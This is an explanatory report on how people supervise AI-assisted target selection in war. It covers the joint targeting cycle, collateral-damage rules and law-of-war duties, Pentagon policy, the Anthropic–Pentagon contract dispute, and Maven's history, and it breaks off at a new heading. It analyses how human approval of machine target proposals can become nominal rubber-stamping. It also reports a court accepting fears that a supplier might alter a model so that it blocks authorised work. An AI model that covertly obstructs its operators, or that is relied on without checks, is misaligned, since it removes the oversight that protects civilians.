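# Human supervision of AI-assisted target selection in war, and how AI speeds up targeting

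## How targets are chosen and where a person can intervene

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack, ranking the choices and matching each with a weapon or some other means. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a computer network. Analysts and planners used to do nearly all of this work. Armed forces now hand part of it to artificial intelligence (AI) programs that pick out objects in satellite pictures, propose targets and pair them with munitions. Some have added language models, which are AI systems trained on text to answer questions, summarise and make suggestions. People who worry about this are usually told that a human still makes the decision. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, according to Defense One's article *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).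 The article describes the software that US Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

What that assurance is worth depends on where in the process the person sits and what they can see from there.

### The targeting cycle

American military staffs work through the six phases of the joint targeting cycle ("joint" means that more than one service takes part). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the phases in detail. A newer edition replaced it in 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same six. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs repeat them for as long as the operation lasts.

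In phase one, the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, sets objectives and priorities. The commander also decides which kinds of target need an immediate response and who else may validate targets or approve the final list.

In phase two, intelligence analysts develop the targets. They start from a system, such as an enemy's air defences or fuel industry, and work down to components, single sites and parts of sites. At each level, they assess how much the enemy depends on the potential target and how easily an attack would disable it. They open an electronic folder of intelligence, planning and legal information for each candidate. Much of this work happens before any war. The regional commands keep target databases for the countries they have plans for, so a folder may be years old when fighting begins.

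Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the analysts have understood what the place is and does. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or with possible civilian use, reasoning that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky ones. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' findings. In validation, a board confirms that the target serves the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when the military may use force). The board can hardly judge whether an attack is lawful without taking a view of what the place is, so validation in effect also checks that the target is what the file says it is. Targets that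 pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

In phase three, a weapons planner, or "weaponeer", studies which parts of the target are vulnerable and picks weapons that could produce the desired effect. The planner then discards the unfeasible options and estimates the consequences of the rest, including harm to nearby civilians.

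Planners from the air, land and sea components then assign aircraft, munitions and sensors to the targets. Because the target folders are long, their staffs summarise each one in a short brief. The commander receives a draft prioritised list and a summary of the plan, and may approve it, reject it or approve it with changes. A military lawyer reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces and advises the commander, who makes the decision. In Defense One's shorter account, taken from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.

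In phase five, the attacking units plan their missions. They are supposed to confirm that the target still matters, that its location is accurate and that no friendly forces are in the way. In phase six, analysts assess the damage, including harm to civilians, and recommend another attack if the first one failed.

Someone could therefore stop a mistaken target during vetting, during validation, when the commander reviews it, or in the cockpit. But people at the later stages mostly work from what people at the earlier stages wrote. A commander with a one-page brief and a pilot with a set of coordinates both rely on the analyst's folder, unless they have the time and means to check the imagery themselves.

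### Planned targets and fleeting ones

The cycle described so far suits deliberate targets, which staffs develop in advance from files. Some have a scheduled time of attack, while others are "on call", meaning the attack is planned but its timing is left open. Dynamic targets turn up during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, and staffs handle them in minutes or hours. Some of these are already on a list, but staffs had not planned to attack them that day. Others are unexpected and have no folder.

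For dynamic targets the staff runs a compressed sequence inside phase five, commonly called the kill chain:

1. Find: sensors detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: analysts identify it and establish exactly where it is.
3. Track: they keep it in view and estimate how long the opportunity will last.
4. Target: operations staff validate it, check it against restrictions and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain the decision to attack.
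5. Engage: the order goes out and the unit attacks.
6. Assess: someone makes a first estimate of the result.

People exercise nearly all their judgement in the fourth step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it must satisfy many requirements, and they allow staffs to begin it during the earlier steps. They also say that an aircraft carrying both the sensors and the weapons may be able to complete the first five steps by itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

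The same standards of care formally apply to deliberate and dynamic targets. The Joint Chiefs concede, however, that staffs may know less about a dynamic target before they strike it. They count a target as fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements, and for a dynamic target someone has to judge this under time pressure. Staffs have longer to check deliberate targets, perhaps months, but the information in the target folder may be out of date by the day of the strike, when the steps of the kill chain only confirm decisions already made.

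### No-strike lists and the collateral damage estimate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers two safeguards that run alongside the cycle. The Joint Staff has since revised it, and the current course uses a later edition.

A no-strike list is a register of places and things that the law of war or the rules of engagement protect. The core categories include schools, medical facilities, water works, dams, nuclear power plants, refugee camps, libraries and religious sites. The regional commander approves the list, and staffs must check every target against the latest version before an attack. A protected place can lose its status, for instance if the enemy stores weapons in a school. The command must then record the new use and take the site off the list before it may strike. It may strike without doing so first if intelligence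 confirms military use and time is short, or if troops are under fire from the site.

One rule requires analysts to record a protected building inside a military base as a separate facility with its own outline, and to assume that it has a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise. The rule protects a building only if somebody has noticed it and knows what it is for. Protected sites and military targets are entries in the same official intelligence database, so a planner who checks the target list against the no-strike list can miss an error in that database.

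The collateral damage estimate is a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian property from a particular weapon on a particular aim point. Trained analysts work through five questions:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would a different weapon or method of attack reduce the harm and still do the job?
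- How many civilians is the attack likely to kill or injure?
- Would that be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and does the decision have to go to a higher level?

The analysis has five levels of increasing detail, the last of which is a casualty estimate. In the 2015 edition, if that estimate exceeded a cut-off number set for the operation, the target became "sensitive" and went to the secretary of defense or the president for review. The Pentagon dropped the cut-off number from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski, then Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected to the change, saying the number had forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. The Pentagon answered that its estimation process is rigorous without the number.

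The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the result is an estimate and that no one should treat it as ground truth. A less obvious limit is that the analyst takes the target's identity from others and estimates the danger to what surrounds it. The 2015 edition reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. If the target file wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks, the analyst may carefully estimate the risk to neighbouring houses but leave out the patients in the clinic.

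The rule about imagery has a similar gap. The images behind an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if the commander waives the limit and intelligence shows no sign of change in the surroundings. According to a footnote, the rule does not require anyone to update the intelligence database on the same schedule, so an estimate can rely on a recent image of the neighbourhood and an old description of the target.

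### In, on and out of the loop

The most common terms for the human role come from engineering. A control loop is a cycle of measuring, deciding and acting, and engineers had long described a person who performed one of those steps as "in the loop". In the debate on weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, did much to establish the three-way division between humans in, on and out of the loop. The legal scholars Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop*, credited the report with starting a lively argument about whether removing people is lawful at all.

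A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person orders it to. A Reaper drone, for example, can fly itself for hours, but only its crew can fire its missiles.

With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles, works this way in its automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, it fires unless they stop it.

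"Out of the loop" means that no person takes part after launch. For example, the Israeli Harpy, a small armed drone, circles an area looking for radar signals and dives on the source when it finds one.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had distinguished the first two arrangements much earlier. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for undersea robots. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Specialists in cockpit automation later called these management by consent and management by exception. If the person does nothing because they are tired, busy or looking at another screen, the machine goes ahead under management by exception but not under management by consent.

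None of these labels was made for software that recommends targets. An autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it, while a decision-support system gathers data, proposes or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. The Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform that US forces use to combine intelligence, view possible targets and plan strikes, is a decision-support system. A treaty or directive that covered only autonomous weapons would not apply to it, even if the software had found the target, chosen the bomb and drafted the order, as long as a person then had to approve it.

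A strike that begins on such a platform therefore counts as "in the loop," the most cautious-sounding arrangement, which means only that a person has to authorize it. The label doesn't indicate whether that person had independent information, enough time, some knowledge of how the system fails, real power to refuse, or a duty to record their reasons.

### When consent works like exception

In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), Human Rights Watch classified some weapons that technically have a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. The same reasoning applies to approval. An approver who reads each proposal and signs only when satisfied is managing by consent, while one who signs unless something looks wrong is managing by exception, whatever the procedure is called.

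Suppose a system proposes 100 targets, ten of which are mistakes. The reviewer has time to examine half the targets properly, notices four out of five mistakes in that half, and never rejects a sound target. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the examined half contains five.

| Arrangement | Strikes | Mistaken strikes | Sound targets left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop, approves only what has been examined | 46 | 1 | 45 |
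| In the loop, approves the rest by default | 96 | 6 | 0 |
| On the loop, vetoes the mistakes that come to light | 96 | 6 | 0 |

The outcomes in the second and third rows are identical, although the reviewer who approves by default pressed a button 96 times and the reviewer on the loop pressed it four times. In both cases the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer notices and stops, is 40 per cent.

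The table also shows where the pressure comes from. The careful approver leaves 45 sound targets unstruck, and a commander in a fast campaign will see that as a failure. Faster software adds proposals and does nothing by itself to lengthen the reviewer's day, so the unexamined share grows unless the staff grows too. The approver then has to hold up the operation or start signing by default. (A person who knows that nothing will happen without a signature may of course look harder than one who is merely watching. Whether people do is a question for experiments, and arithmetic can't settle it.)

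Approval of a package raises a different difficulty, which was in the doctrine well before AI. In phase four the commander rules on the whole draft list. Someone should already have examined each target individually at validation, and the commander can strike out entries, but the commander is deciding whether this set of targets, in this order and with these aircraft, serves the objectives. The board that prepares the decision deliberately stays at that level. It has representatives from all the components, and its model agenda runs from the last day's progress to the next day's plan and then to approval of the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn it against becoming "over-involved in tactical-level decision making".

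Reviewing a plan as a whole is a reasonable use of a senior officer's time, but the officer's approval is weak evidence that anyone at that level checked a particular building. A commander may have excellent grounds for approving the plan and still have no view on whether one of its targets is a barracks. If each target has a one per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a list of 100 has only about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes, and a list of 300 about 5 per cent.

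The Joint Chiefs caution commanders that removing one seemingly isolated target may make an entire list ineffective, so that the staff needs a different set of targets to produce the same effect. An officer with a vague doubt about number 214, perhaps based only on a line in a summary, has to weigh it against that risk. The analysts and the validation board in phase two are better placed to reject a target, because they consider targets one at a time with the folder open. Software that proposes targets is also used in phase two. If the people there check less because the software has already checked, the commander's signature two phases later will not make up for the missed checks.

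## What law, military policy and suppliers' terms require of the human

Rules record what governments and companies have promised, which may differ greatly from what tired staff do with two hundred files open. They still matter, because how much protection human decision-making offers depends on the duties attached to it. For American forces, those duties come from the law of war and a Pentagon directive. Until 2026, the contract terms of one AI supplier, Anthropic, added two further limits.

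### Duties in attack

The law of war places duties on people, not software. The fullest statement of an attacker's duties is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it, but American government lawyers accept many of its targeting rules as customary law that binds every state.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. A building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building does not qualify just because it was a barracks ten years ago.

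Article 57, on precautions, bears most directly on supervision. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

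The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if their status is in doubt, and to presume that an army is not using a house or a school if that is unclear. The United States long denied that this second presumption was customary law. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to require decision-makers to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. Neither text sets a probability threshold for doubt. If a program gives a building a confidence score of 87 per cent, somebody still has to judge whether the remaining doubt is serious. To do that, they need to know what the score measures and how often the program has been wrong at that level.

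Nowhere do these rules say that a human must approve each target. They demand verification by the people who plan or decide, and those people may rely on software, as commanders have always relied on scouts and staff officers, provided that the reliance is reasonable. An officer who approves a proposal without any check, when a check was feasible, has kept a human in the loop and still breached Article 57. (It can work the other way round too. A ship's crew that switches its guns to automatic against missiles coming in over empty sea has probably done all that the law asks.)

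### When time is short by choice

Much therefore depends on what "feasible" means. Two protocols to the UN weapons convention, both binding on the United States, define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Lawyers apply the test to what the decision-maker knew or should have found out at the time.

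If a missile launcher is about to fire, the enemy has set the deadline, and hardly anyone would argue that the commander must wait for a second set of images. But if the staff has four minutes to review a fixed building that has been in a target database for years, the commander has set the deadline by wanting a certain number of strikes on the first day.

A tempo that the attacker chose seems to excuse a limited check only when delay would sacrifice a military advantage at that particular target. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so the commander has to ask what would be lost by waiting another hour. At a launcher park, the delay might let the launchers escape, whereas at an administrative building it would often make no difference. A commander could reasonably argue that the tempo of the whole campaign should count too, because an enemy under slow attack disperses, hides its launchers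 and shoots back, and the definition expressly allows for military considerations. But judging each target separately seems closer to the text. It also deals with the excuse that the staff was too small, since a command that could buy software to produce a thousand candidates could presumably have assigned more people to check them, or struck fewer.

Some legal authority supports treating preparation as part of the duty. In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reported that the obligation to do everything feasible is high but not absolute. It also said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence about targets. On that view, a command that doesn't set up such a system can fail in its precautions months before anyone approves a strike.

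The same committee's report also illustrates how little the law may do after a mistaken strike, although its example did not involve AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. Several people had approved the strike, each relying on someone else's record. The committee recommended no prosecution. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The United States paid compensation to China.

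### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

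The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The closest thing to one is in a paper that the United States submitted to a UN meeting in 2018. According to that paper, the appropriate level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon, and judgment does not require manual control; broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon may be enough.

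The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. It permits weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but some are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Defense One's statement that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target is true of semi-autonomous weapons by definition, but the department has no general ban on autonomous weapons.

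It is less clear how far this applies to decision-support software. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon mentions functions that sound much like Maven's, including identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators and ranking selected targets by priority. The directive therefore covers software that proposes targets when the software is part of a weapon. But a stand-alone platform such as Maven has no weapon of its own, and the directive excludes unarmed platforms. A lawyer could argue that Maven is part of the weapons it supports, because the Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes related equipment and services. Even then, the combination would count as semi-autonomous as long as a person selected the targets, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review.

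The 2023 edition was still in force in summer 2026. The Arms Control Association treated it as current in its July/August issue. Later in July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that the definitions needed an update because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### Control, judgment and the Red Cross position

An alternative to the American wording is "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed in 2013 that states should require it over individual attacks, and the Stop Killer Robots coalition and many governments took up the phrase. Its supporters chose "control" because they want a person to be able to direct and stop the violence. They added "meaningful" to rule out a person who presses a button when prompted without knowing what the prompt is based on.

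American officials have resisted the word "control". They argue that it implies hands-on operation, and that less control can sometimes protect civilians, since a missile that homes in on its target may hit more accurately than one that a frightened operator steers. Critics answer that "appropriate" lets the armed forces set their own standard. Both objections have some merit, and the campaigners have themselves struggled to define "meaningful". In 2024 and 2025 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons worked with drafts that combined both sides' terms, as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

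With decision-support software, an officer who approves a strike from a screen has complete control of the weapon, since nothing happens without the order. But the officer may not have judged whether the building is a barracks. "Judgment" therefore describes this problem better than "control", even though the United States prefers the word partly because it is permissive.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a recognised role as guardian of the law of war, has called for a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people, and restrict other autonomous weapons. It does not ask for a ban on decision-support systems, and it accepts that they might help staffs find and use information about civilians. But it insists that these systems must support human decisions and not replace them, because the rules on distinction,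 precautions and proportionality require judgments about a particular situation by people who answer for them. In its view, users must therefore be able to question a system's output and weigh it against other information. Armed forces usually describe faster decisions as a benefit of AI, but Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, two ICRC advisers, argued in 2023 that haste contributes to mistaken strikes, so slowing a decision down can have both military and humanitarian value.

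### Five tests of meaningful supervision

None of these standards can be applied directly to an actual staff at work. Two academic accounts come closer. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American defence analysts, wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) after Scharre had led the group that drafted the first version of the directive. They proposed three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
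- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, derives two conditions for such control from a theory of moral responsibility. "Tracking" requires the whole system, people included, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts of the situation. One way to check this is to ask whether a strike would have stopped if the building had been a clinic. "Tracing" requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and is in a position to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for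 the outcome.

Both accounts are about autonomous systems, so they need some adapting to apply to a person who reviews a machine's proposals. If the reviewer sees only the platform's own summary and the underlying record is wrong, a clinic can look identical to a barracks, and the approval cannot track the difference however careful the reviewer is. The reviewer therefore needs information that does not come from the same record, and enough time to use it. Without that time, the decision is neither informed nor, in Horowitz and Scharre's sense, conscious.

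Their third component and the tracing condition both require knowledge of the system. A reviewer benefits most from knowing how the system fails, because that determines what to check in the time available. Neither account lists the power to refuse separately, but tracking is impossible without it, because a reviewer who recognises the clinic but cannot stop the attack has made no difference. The philosophers were concerned with moral responsibility, not record-keeping, but in practice tracing also needs a record of who made a decision and on what grounds, because an inquiry can hardly attribute the decision without one.

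| Test | Observation that would show a pass | Observation that would show a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The log shows that the reviewer opened recent imagery or another source that does not derive from the target record | The reviewer saw only the system's summary, or several "sources" copied from one database entry |
| Enough time | Reviewers catch about as many planted errors at wartime pace as they do unhurried | The catch rate falls as the number of proposals rises |
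| Knowledge of how the system fails | The reviewer can name the kinds of site that the software gets wrong and checks those harder | The reviewer knows one overall accuracy figure, or none |
| Real power to refuse | Refusals happen, they hold, and junior staff who make them suffer no penalty | Superiors override refusals without new evidence, or resubmit the target until somebody signs |
| Traceable decision | An outsider can reconstruct who decided, what they had in front of them and why | The record consists of a name and a time |

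Some ordinary statistics, such as how often a unit refuses proposals, are poor evidence of whether it checks them. A unit that never refuses one may have given up checking, or it may have excellent software. To tell which, someone has to know in advance which proposals are wrong. Airport security services handle the same problem by inserting images of fictitious weapons into screeners' X-ray images and counting how many the screeners notice. An army could do the same in exercises by adding false entries to target files.

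One objection to the tests is Horowitz and Scharre's own warning against defining control so strictly that familiar weapons of the past would fail. Another is that target selection without AI would certainly have failed these tests at times, and in Belgrade it plainly failed the first. A failure therefore shows that human approval was a weak safeguard in that instance, which is what the assurance is about, but it does not show that AI is to blame.

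The other objection is that no single person in a large staff could pass all five tests, so the tests should apply to the staff as a whole. This is partly right, because an analyst who has the independent information and a commander who has the power to refuse may supervise well together, but only if the analyst's doubt reaches the commander before the strike.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

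A supplier can in principle require more than the law does. Anthropic tried to do so, and the resulting court record is an unusually good source on what such terms can achieve. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used versions made for national security work. The terms for that work were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025, while they were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses".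 Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said Anthropic's limits on Claude's use followed from knowing how its models behave and fail, and that he did not wish to second-guess military operations. On surveillance, the company argued that "lawful" was too weak a standard because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

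The Pentagon's central argument was that the government, not a supplier, should control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over them. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made the same point in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but have no comparable hold on a software company's management. A supplier's restriction can also hamper the military when time is short. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic's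 leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The judge later noticed that the first option treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused to agree. On 27 February, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

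Two American courts have since reached opposite results, under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it due process, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found no support for this in the record, because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has delivered it, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model.

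On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to keep it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In an April order quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the same judges had accepted that the company's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation. At the hearing in May, two of them dwelt on how unpredictable such models are. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had used the model's unpredictability to argue for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions, while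 the judges saw it as a reason why the Pentagon might distrust the supplier.

The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One critic of the decision, Frazier (2026), argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the statute where Congress's own words support a different reading. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

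The disputed ban on lethal autonomous warfare mattered less for target selection with a human in the loop than the publicity suggests, because such a ban does not stop a staff from using Claude to help find, summarise or rank targets that a person then approves. The court's account of the terms includes nothing about how carefully that person must check the targets. The company also could not have enforced the limit, which was purely contractual.

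The replacement clause, "any lawful use", leaves the human role to the law of war, which does not require approval of each target, and otherwise to Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can rewrite. If the department let a model select targets by itself within the law, a supplier on those terms would have no contractual grounds to object.

### Congress and the UN weapons convention

A secretary would find legislation harder to rewrite, and the dispute gave Congress a reason to legislate. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* records that some lawmakers called for statutory rules on military AI. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human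 responsibility" over force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes what Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed. Most of the text follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would add to the directive a requirement that human operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its action. Operators would have to receive adequate monitoring data and have fail-safe mechanisms for taking manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in a central repository. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work in realistic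 conditions against an adapting enemy, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Of the five tests, the draft best meets the one for traceability, and the incident repository would help reviewers learn how the software fails. The draft also includes the power to intervene. Its list does not cover how long a reviewer should have for each target, or information from outside the system. Most of the list suits a machine that acts on its own and may need to be stopped, but an officer who receives 300 proposals can already stop any of them by not signing.

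Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, saw important gaps in how the Senate proposals would protect civilians. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the final bill. The committee's rules were not yet law on 8 December, the date of the House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

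International rules are further off. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries, and its parties opened their seventh review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a critic of the result, reports that a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and during the week it and the United States weakened the proposal. Early on Saturday 21 November, Russia was still refusing the word "negotiate". The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it should contain or whether it would bind anyone. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls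 short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Even the protocol that the majority wanted would have dealt with autonomous weapons, and would not have applied to Maven unless its drafters had extended it to decision support. When Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, condemned the delay, she named "AI in the targeting cycle" among the technologies already on the battlefield.

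## How AI shortens the work: system descriptions, exercises and timed trials

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, estimated that before the Pentagon had software like Maven, its intelligence staffs spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If Cukor is even roughly right, a command could make targeting several times faster and still give its analysts more time to think about each target than they had before. It could also use the saved time to work on more targets, so it helps to know which steps became shorter and whether anyone measured the quality of the work as well as its speed.

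### From drone footage to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrow job of finding objects in drone video. The United States was filming far more in Afghanistan and Iraq than its analysts could watch. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson told Jon Bateman in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026) that in one case five people watched the feeds all day and still missed a lot. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Manson's book *Project Maven*, published the same year.

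Cukor's team chose computer vision, in which engineers train a program on labelled pictures until it can mark similar objects in new ones. By the end of 2017 its algorithms were running on drone footage in Somalia. The special operators there found them useless and disconnected them, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. A contractor helped the operators get more out of the software, and during one raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

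Google supplied some of the early algorithms but, after thousands of employees protested in 2018, decided not to renew its contract. By then Cukor wanted a single map on which an officer could click a white dot, take the coordinates and send a weapon there. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing the platform for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to the Ukrainians, calling them "points of interest" so that the United States would not seem to be choosing targets. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day. In one case Manson described in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about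 it.

The name "Maven" now refers to two things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces the Pentagon's maps and analyses its imagery, took over the image-recognition work in January 2023 and calls it NGA Maven. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform, which displays NGA Maven's detections along with much other information. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, put the platform wholly under the Pentagon's digital and AI office and made it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

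Outsiders don't seem to know how many people use it. CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 by taking a figure of 20,000 from May 2025 and applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Manson said in March 2026 that it had more than 25,000 accounts.

### Where the time is saved

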